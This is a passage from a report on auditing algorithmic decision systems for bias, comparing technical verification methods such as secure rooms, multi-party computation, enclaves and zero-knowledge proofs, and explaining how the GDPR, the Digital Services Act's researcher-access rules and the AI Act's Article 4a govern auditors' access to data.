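To save time, an organisation can lock in all its predictions, then prove a random sample of them. If it had falsified 10% of the predictions, checking 100 would miss all the false ones only about 3 times in 100,000. But a sample of 100 could easily miss a few false predictions, which matters when a group has only 30 members.

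The proof applies to the committed model, but the organisation might use a different one for real decisions. Scaramuzza and colleagues suggest addressing this with certificates from protected hardware that identify the program in use, or with a tamper-evident log of every decision.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | Who can read the records during the analysis | Main cost | What the auditor has to trust | Freedom to ask new questions |
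|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure room | The auditor and the holder | Travel and months of arrangements | The holder provides the full data | High, within the access agreement |
| Remote code | The holder | Staff time to review requests | The holder runs the code on the real data | Any code the holder approves |
| Multi-party computation | Nobody, unless the organisations pool their shares | Low for totals, high for running models | The organisations follow the procedure | Mostly calculations planned in advance |
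| Protected hardware | Nobody outside the enclave | Up to about twice the computing time | The chip and its manufacturer | Any code both sides approve |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The holder, plus the auditor for any test records it supplies | Over 100,000 times the computing time for a small model | The mathematics, and that the committed model is the one in use | One fixed calculation for each proof |

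Secure rooms and remote code suit an auditor who doesn't yet know what to look for. The cryptographic methods are better for repeating an agreed test, such as a yearly impact ratio, when the parties don't trust each other with the data. Multi-party computation is also useful when one organisation holds the decisions and another holds the group labels.

### What the mathematics can't check

None of these methods checks whether the data is complete or accurate. If an employer loads only its headquarters file, the auditor's code will report perfect parity, and a proof of that result will be valid. A proof can also be valid when outcomes were recorded wrongly or too few rejected applicants took part. Committing to the data before the audit prevents later changes but not earlier ones, so the auditor still needs to compare totals with an outside source.

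Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that a certificate based on test data known in advance may not hold once the model is in use. In their remedy, the organisation finishes its model and commits to it before the auditor tests it on fresh data that are independent of both the model and its training data.

Luck and colleagues prove that a model passing such a test will also have the certified property in use, within a small error that the auditor can calculate. Because nobody could have fitted the model to those particular people, they are like any other random sample, and ordinary confidence intervals apply. The guarantee covers only the population the auditor sampled, so it may no longer hold if different kinds of people start applying.

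This rules out public benchmark datasets, and the auditor can't reuse a test set once the organisation has learned much of it. An auditor who tests a system every year may therefore need a new group of people with known labels each time. Keeping the test records inside an enclave might let the auditor reuse them for longer, since the organisation would see only the results.

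## What the law asks of data holders and auditors

The law partly determines whether an auditor gets real records, an encrypted total or nothing at all. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits what organisations may do with personal data, including sharing it. The Digital Services Act (DSA) gives some researchers a right to data from the largest online platforms. The AI Act lets organisations use sensitive data to look for bias in their own systems.

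### How much data is adequate

The GDPR's data minimisation principle requires personal data to be "adequate" for a purpose as well as "limited to what is necessary". Data holders tend to stress "limited", which they read as requiring a justification for every row and column and making it safer to leave data out. Auditors stress "adequate", because a file they can't use to answer their question doesn't meet the requirement, however little data it contains.

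The first hiring example shows why both words matter. An auditor with 250 records would miss the 12-point gap about half the time, while one with 1,000 would rarely miss it. Sharing 250 records exposes fewer people, but for an audit that may well fail. If the purpose is to detect a gap of that size, 1,000 records are easier to defend. The same purpose doesn't justify sharing names once the holder has matched the records. The holder and auditor can settle much of this by first writing down which groups the audit will compare, which metric it will use, and how small a gap it has to detect.

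The GDPR's data minimisation principle requires personal data to be "adequate", but an auditor can't use that word to demand data. The principle limits how organisations handle personal data and doesn't oblige them to share any, so an employer that refuses every request doesn't breach it. An auditor who wants data against the holder's wishes needs another law, and the GDPR still applies to whatever the holder then shares. Lewis Silkin's *EDPB guidelines on the DSA-GDPR interplay* (2025), a law firm's commentary on draft guidance, states that each use of personal data under the Digital Services Act (DSA) still needs a legal basis in the GDPR and has to respect minimisation.

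### When coded records are still personal data

The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous data, so data holders and auditors have reason to ask whether a file with codes instead of names still counts as personal data.

The leading case began with the failure of a Spanish bank, Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, asked the former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should get compensation. It pseudonymised some of the comments and sent them to the audit firm Deloitte, and several people complained that nobody had told them. The press release on the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) sets out two conclusions that matter for audits:

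- Pseudonymised data are not personal data for everyone in every case. If the coding effectively prevents a recipient from identifying anyone, the data may be anonymous for that recipient.
- The organisation that collected the data still has to tell people who will receive it. This duty depends on whether the organisation itself could identify them when it collected the data, and not on what the recipient can do.

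The court sent the case back to a lower court, but the parties withdrew it in December 2025, so no judge applied the first conclusion to Deloitte's file. The EU's data protection supervisor still regards the ruling as "fully valid and binding", LaCasse reports in *SRB pseudonymization case withdrawn from EU General Court*. An employer should therefore tell applicants at the start that auditors may receive their data, even if it plans to send only coded records.

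The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, applied the ruling in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, published for comment in July 2026. Two examples in the draft closely match two kinds of auditor. In the first, a retailer sends customer records to an agency that analyses them on the retailer's behalf. The records are personal data for the agency because the retailer can identify the customers. In the second, a hospital sends coded patient records to an independent institute that chooses its own research question and methods. Whether those records are personal data for the institute depends on what the institute could do with them.

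An auditor who designs the audit independently is in the institute's position, so coded records could, at least in principle, be anonymous to that auditor. An auditor who only carries out a company's instructions is in the agency's position.

In practice, few record-level audit files are likely to qualify. The chance of identifying someone doesn't have to be zero, but the EDPB requires it to be insignificant, taking into account everything the recipient could reasonably do, including hiring a specialist. A file with each applicant's age, district, race and work history would often fail, because nearly every row is unique. Several other parts of the draft also bear on audits:

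- **Small groups.** If the protection fails for some people in a file, the whole file counts as personal data unless the holder separates those records. An employer couldn't treat a file as anonymous just because its largest groups were safe.
- **Contracts.** An auditor's promise not to identify anyone can support technical protection but can't replace it, since the parties can change a contract or ignore it.
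- **Passing data on.** If the auditor is likely to give the file to someone who may be able to identify people, the data are personal for that transfer and indirectly for the auditor too. This makes it harder to publish records so that others can check the audit, as ProPublica did with COMPAS.
- **Summary tables.** A table of totals can also contain personal data if someone can use it to work out facts about one person, for example by subtracting one table from another.

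The EDPB took comments until 30 October 2026. In July, according to the law firm SKW Schwarz, EU institutions were also negotiating changes to the GDPR that concern the definition of personal data. For now, it is safer to treat any audit file with one row per person as personal data unless the holder can demonstrate that it is anonymous.

### Who can demand data from a platform

The DSA gives researchers the right to data that the GDPR does not. It covers online platforms and search engines that at least 10% of the EU's population use each month, once the European Commission has designated them. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from the Irish regulator, describes two routes:

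| | Public data | Vetted access |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Material that anyone can see on the service, such as public posts | Data the platform holds internally, such as what each user saw |
| Who decides | The platform | A national regulator |
| Who can apply | Researchers who are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and can protect the data | Researchers who also belong to a research organisation and promise to publish their results free of charge |
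| Permitted purpose | Studying "systemic risks" in the EU | The same, plus testing how well the platform reduces those risks |

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) sets the conditions for researchers' access to platform data. *Art. 40 DSA*, a page by the Nordic law firm Hannes Snellman, reproduces it in full. Access is for research on systemic risks, which include harm to fundamental rights, so a study of whether a platform shows job adverts less often to women should fit that purpose. A commercial audit firm can't use either of the Article's routes to data. A newsroom such as ProPublica probably isn't a research organisation, but researchers at non-profit bodies can ask for public data.

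Researchers request public data directly from the platform. Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) states that a regulator can't submit the request for them. Platforms have provided this access through research interfaces that omit many posts and data fields.

Under vetted access, a regulator decides whether a researcher gets the data, rather than the platform. This regulator is the Digital Services Coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base. It checks the researcher and then sends the platform a binding "reasoned request". For many large American platforms, the regulator is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. Researchers can also apply through the regulator in their own country, which makes a first assessment and forwards it with the application to the platform's regulator.

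*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050*, in force since late October 2025, sets out the detailed rules. Applicants must explain why they need each kind of data and why the request is proportionate. This again applies the minimisation principle, but here an outside authority decides what is necessary after hearing from the researcher. If the same data are available elsewhere, applicants must justify asking the platform, for instance by showing that the other source is unreliable.

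Under the rules, a reasoned request also legally obliges the platform to share data, which gives it a basis in the GDPR for providing personal data, including sensitive data. This addresses the common objection that data protection law forbids sharing. The researchers need their own legal basis. For ordinary personal data, this can be a task in the public interest or a legitimate interest. For sensitive data, it can be a substantial public interest or scientific research.

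### How the form of access is chosen

The regulator also decides how the researcher will access the data. The platform might transmit the records, or the researcher might analyse them in a secure environment run by the platform or another organisation. Platforms publish the form of access they prefer for each kind of data, but the regulator doesn't have to follow that preference. The choice depends on the sensitivity of the data, the risks to trade secrets and the platform's security, and whether the researcher could still answer their research question.

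If the regulator chooses a secure environment, its operator has to show that it limits researchers to the data in the request, logs their access, and gives them enough computing power. An audit that has to resample millions of rows could fail for lack of computing power alone.

After that, the platform can't add its own conditions on the use of personal data. It also can't impose deletion rules or ban standard software in a way that hinders the research, unless the request allows this. The Commission says these limits are partly meant to let researchers combine the data with other sources, which the public interfaces of Meta and TikTok restrict. Platforms must also provide codebooks and logs of changes.

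### When a platform can ask for a change

A platform can ask the regulator to amend a request only if it doesn't have access to the data, or if providing access would create significant weaknesses in its security or in the protection of confidential information, such as trade secrets. The platform must then propose another way to meet the purpose of the request. Commercial reasons can justify stricter conditions but not an automatic refusal.

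If the platform objects at every stage, the timetable looks like this:

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The regulator decides whether to issue the request | 80 working days, or longer with reasons |
| The platform asks for a change | 15 days |
| The regulator accepts or rejects the change | 15 days |
| The platform asks for mediation | 5 working days |
| Both sides agree on a mediator and begin | 20 working days |
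| Mediation | At most 40 working days |

These limits add up to about 33 weeks, not counting holidays or the time the platform then needs to prepare the data. The regulator can shorten the process by declining mediation. If it agrees to mediation and the talks fail, its earlier decision stands. The platform pays for the mediation.

The first ground could be a serious obstacle for audits of discrimination. A platform that never recorded its users' race can truthfully reply that it doesn't have the data, and no regulator can order it to hand them over. The researcher would have to ask for individual records and add race labels from volunteers or another source, which makes the request more intrusive and harder to justify.

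### ChatGPT, a fine and the 2026 guidelines

According to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), the Commission extended these rules in August 2026 by designating ChatGPT as a very large search engine, and Reddit and Roblox as very large platforms. Newly designated services have four months to comply, so researcher access to them should begin in December 2026. The right of access applies to the designated service, not to an employer that uses an OpenAI model in its own software to rank job applicants.

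Enforcement has so far mattered most for public data. The Commission fined X €120 million for breaches that included its treatment of researchers. Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* describes how the Commission limits a platform's freedom to restrict access in the decision, which a US congressional committee released. Fines under the Act can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, so the Commission could impose much larger ones. Researchers may not be able to enforce the right themselves, because the case law hasn't settled whether individuals can sue a large platform for breaking the Act, as Peers notes.

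Auditors can infer little about vetted access from the fine, because vetted access is a separate procedure that started only in late 2025. A regulator could grant requests and researchers could still receive unusable files, so whether they can complete audits with what they receive will be a better test of vetted access than the number of requests granted.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR*, adopted in final form on 17 September 2026, has sections on subjects such as illegal content, advertising, recommendation systems and the protection of minors, but none on Article 40. Its most useful point for researchers is that the Digital Services Coordinators, the Commission and the data protection authorities should consult one another when a case falls under both laws. This should reduce the risk that one authority orders a platform to share data and another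 penalises it for doing so.

The EDPB also writes that data minimisation can help platforms reduce systemic risks, though it can leave an auditor with less to examine. Digital Watch's *EDPB adopts scientific research data guidelines and Europrivacy opinions* reported that separate EDPB guidelines on scientific research were still a draft, open for comment until 25 June.

### The dispute over what counts as "data"

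Neither the DSA nor the delegated regulation defines "data". *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) examines how platforms have used this freedom. It covers ten responses to the Commission's consultation in late 2024, submitted on behalf of 15 of the 25 designated services, and the catalogues of available data that platforms began to publish in November 2025.

Annabell concludes that platforms narrow "data" to sets of numbers they have already defined, aggregated and anonymised, but the limits they want differ. Booking.com and Amazon argued that the word should cover only raw quantitative datasets, while X objected to giving access to raw data. Meta said that platforms shouldn't have to build new logging systems to create data, and questioned whether researchers would be competent to handle the data they received.

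The catalogues vary too. Meta and Google mostly link to datasets and interfaces that already existed, while TikTok, Amazon and Temu mainly list quantitative measures. Zalando, the German fashion retailer, offers the widest range, including results of experiments on its users and documents about content moderation.

Annabell is mainly concerned about scholars who work with texts, images and documents. An auditor measuring a gap between groups has less reason to object to numerical data. Predefined totals are still a problem, though, because pooling can hide or reverse the gap and the auditor can't regroup the figures.

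The platforms have some good arguments. A full history of what a person viewed is almost certainly unique, so removing the name gives little protection. Records of how a ranking system scored each post could help spammers exploit it or reveal trade secrets to a competitor. Even the catalogues can create risks, which the Commission tells platforms to consider when publishing them. Meta's point about new data also has some support in the rules, since a platform can validly ask for a change because the data does not exist. A duty to log more about every user would be hard to reconcile with data minimisation.

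The Commission's text is nevertheless much closer to the researchers' reading. Its examples of data researchers can request include individual histories of exposure and engagement, the information used to personalise recommendations, experiments on new features and records of changes to moderation systems. It also states that the catalogues needn't be complete and don't limit what researchers can request. Privacy and security concerns are mostly reasons to use a secure environment, which the regulator can require, rather than to share only totals.

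Meta's distinction between existing and new data can be hard to apply. Suppose a platform stores its users' sex in one table and the adverts they saw in another. Joining them creates a new table but requires no new information about anyone, so an auditor's request for it seems reasonable. But an auditor might also ask which adverts the algorithm considered and rejected for each user. If the platform discards the rejected adverts within seconds, it would have to start recording them. Regulators will probably have to decide such cases one at a time.

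### Using sensitive data to look for bias

The GDPR gives extra protection to special categories of data, such as ethnic origin, health, religion and sexual orientation. Sex and age aren't among them, so an audit that compares women with men faces a lower legal barrier than one that compares ethnic groups. The AI Act contains a specific permission for cases that involve special categories.

The original permission, analysed in van Bekkum's *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (2024), covered only providers of high-risk AI systems, meaning the companies that develop them or put them on the market. An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) replaced it with a new Article 4a on 27 July 2026. Article 4a also covers providers of other AI systems and models, and "deployers", the organisations that use them. Lawmakers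 rejected the Commission's plan to relax the test from "strictly necessary" to "necessary", according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

An employer can therefore use ethnic group labels to check its own hiring software, whether or not it built the software. Lawmakers also gave the example of tools that public authorities use to assess applications for permits and licences. But all of the following conditions apply, and several of them make an outside audit harder:

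| Condition in Article 4a | What it means for an outside auditor |
|---|---|
| Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, can't do the job effectively | Tests in which synthetic records hid disparities help an organisation to show this |
| The organisation limits re-use and applies up-to-date protection, including pseudonymisation | It can't freely move the labels to a later project |
| It controls and documents who has access | The auditor can ask to see that documentation |
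| No other party receives the sensitive data or has access to them | The auditor can't have the labelled records |
| It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or when the retention period ends if that is sooner | The auditor may arrive too late to repeat the test |
| It records why the processing was strictly necessary | The auditor can compare the stated reason with the test |

The Act's fourth condition is decisive. It requires that the sensitive data are "not transmitted, transferred or otherwise accessed by other parties". An independent auditor is neither the provider nor the deployer, so it very likely counts as another party. A contractor working on the organisation's instructions might not, but the text is unclear. It is also unclear whether an organisation could split encrypted labels among several institutions, as Meta did in the US, since each would receive shares of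 the data.

The organisation can still run the auditor's code itself and release only the results. A table of decisions by ethnic group doesn't give the auditor the underlying labels, as long as nobody can work out one person's ethnicity from it, and adding noise can help ensure this. The auditor would then have to trust that the organisation used all the records and ran the right code, because the same condition prevents the auditor from checking.

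Article 4a permits organisations outside the original high-risk provider rule to process sensitive data to check for bias, but does not require them to. A company that does not want to know whether its software discriminates can still choose not to collect the labels. An outside auditor who wants to process sensitive data needs a different legal basis, such as the explicit consent of volunteers or the GDPR's provision for scientific research.

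### Employers and public agencies

These rules give outsiders no right to data in settings where algorithms may do the most harm to individuals. Under Article 40, a university can ask a regulator to order TikTok to provide records of what its users saw, but it cannot demand records from an employer that uses an algorithm to reject applicants or a welfare office that uses one to select people for fraud investigations. Article 4a lets both organisations look for bias but gives outsiders no right to see what they find.

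Auditors have used other routes to data, each with limits. ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores through a public records request, which works only for public bodies and data the law doesn't exempt. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights investigated the childcare benefit cases as an official equality body. New York City's hiring law requires employers to publish impact ratios but doesn't require them to share the underlying records. In the EU, people can also ask an organisation for the personal data it holds about them and pass it to an auditor, although the people who do this may not be representative.

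The largest platforms hold more data than most agencies or employers, which is a good reason to regulate them first, but it doesn't explain why a researcher should have a stronger right to find out who saw a job advert than who got the job. The DSA procedure could be adapted to hiring and public benefits if lawmakers gave a regulator the power to vet auditors, decide what data they need and choose a secure form of access. Lawmakers would also have to change or clarify the ban on access by other parties, or auditors still couldn't examine the ethnic labels that organisations collect under Article 4a.
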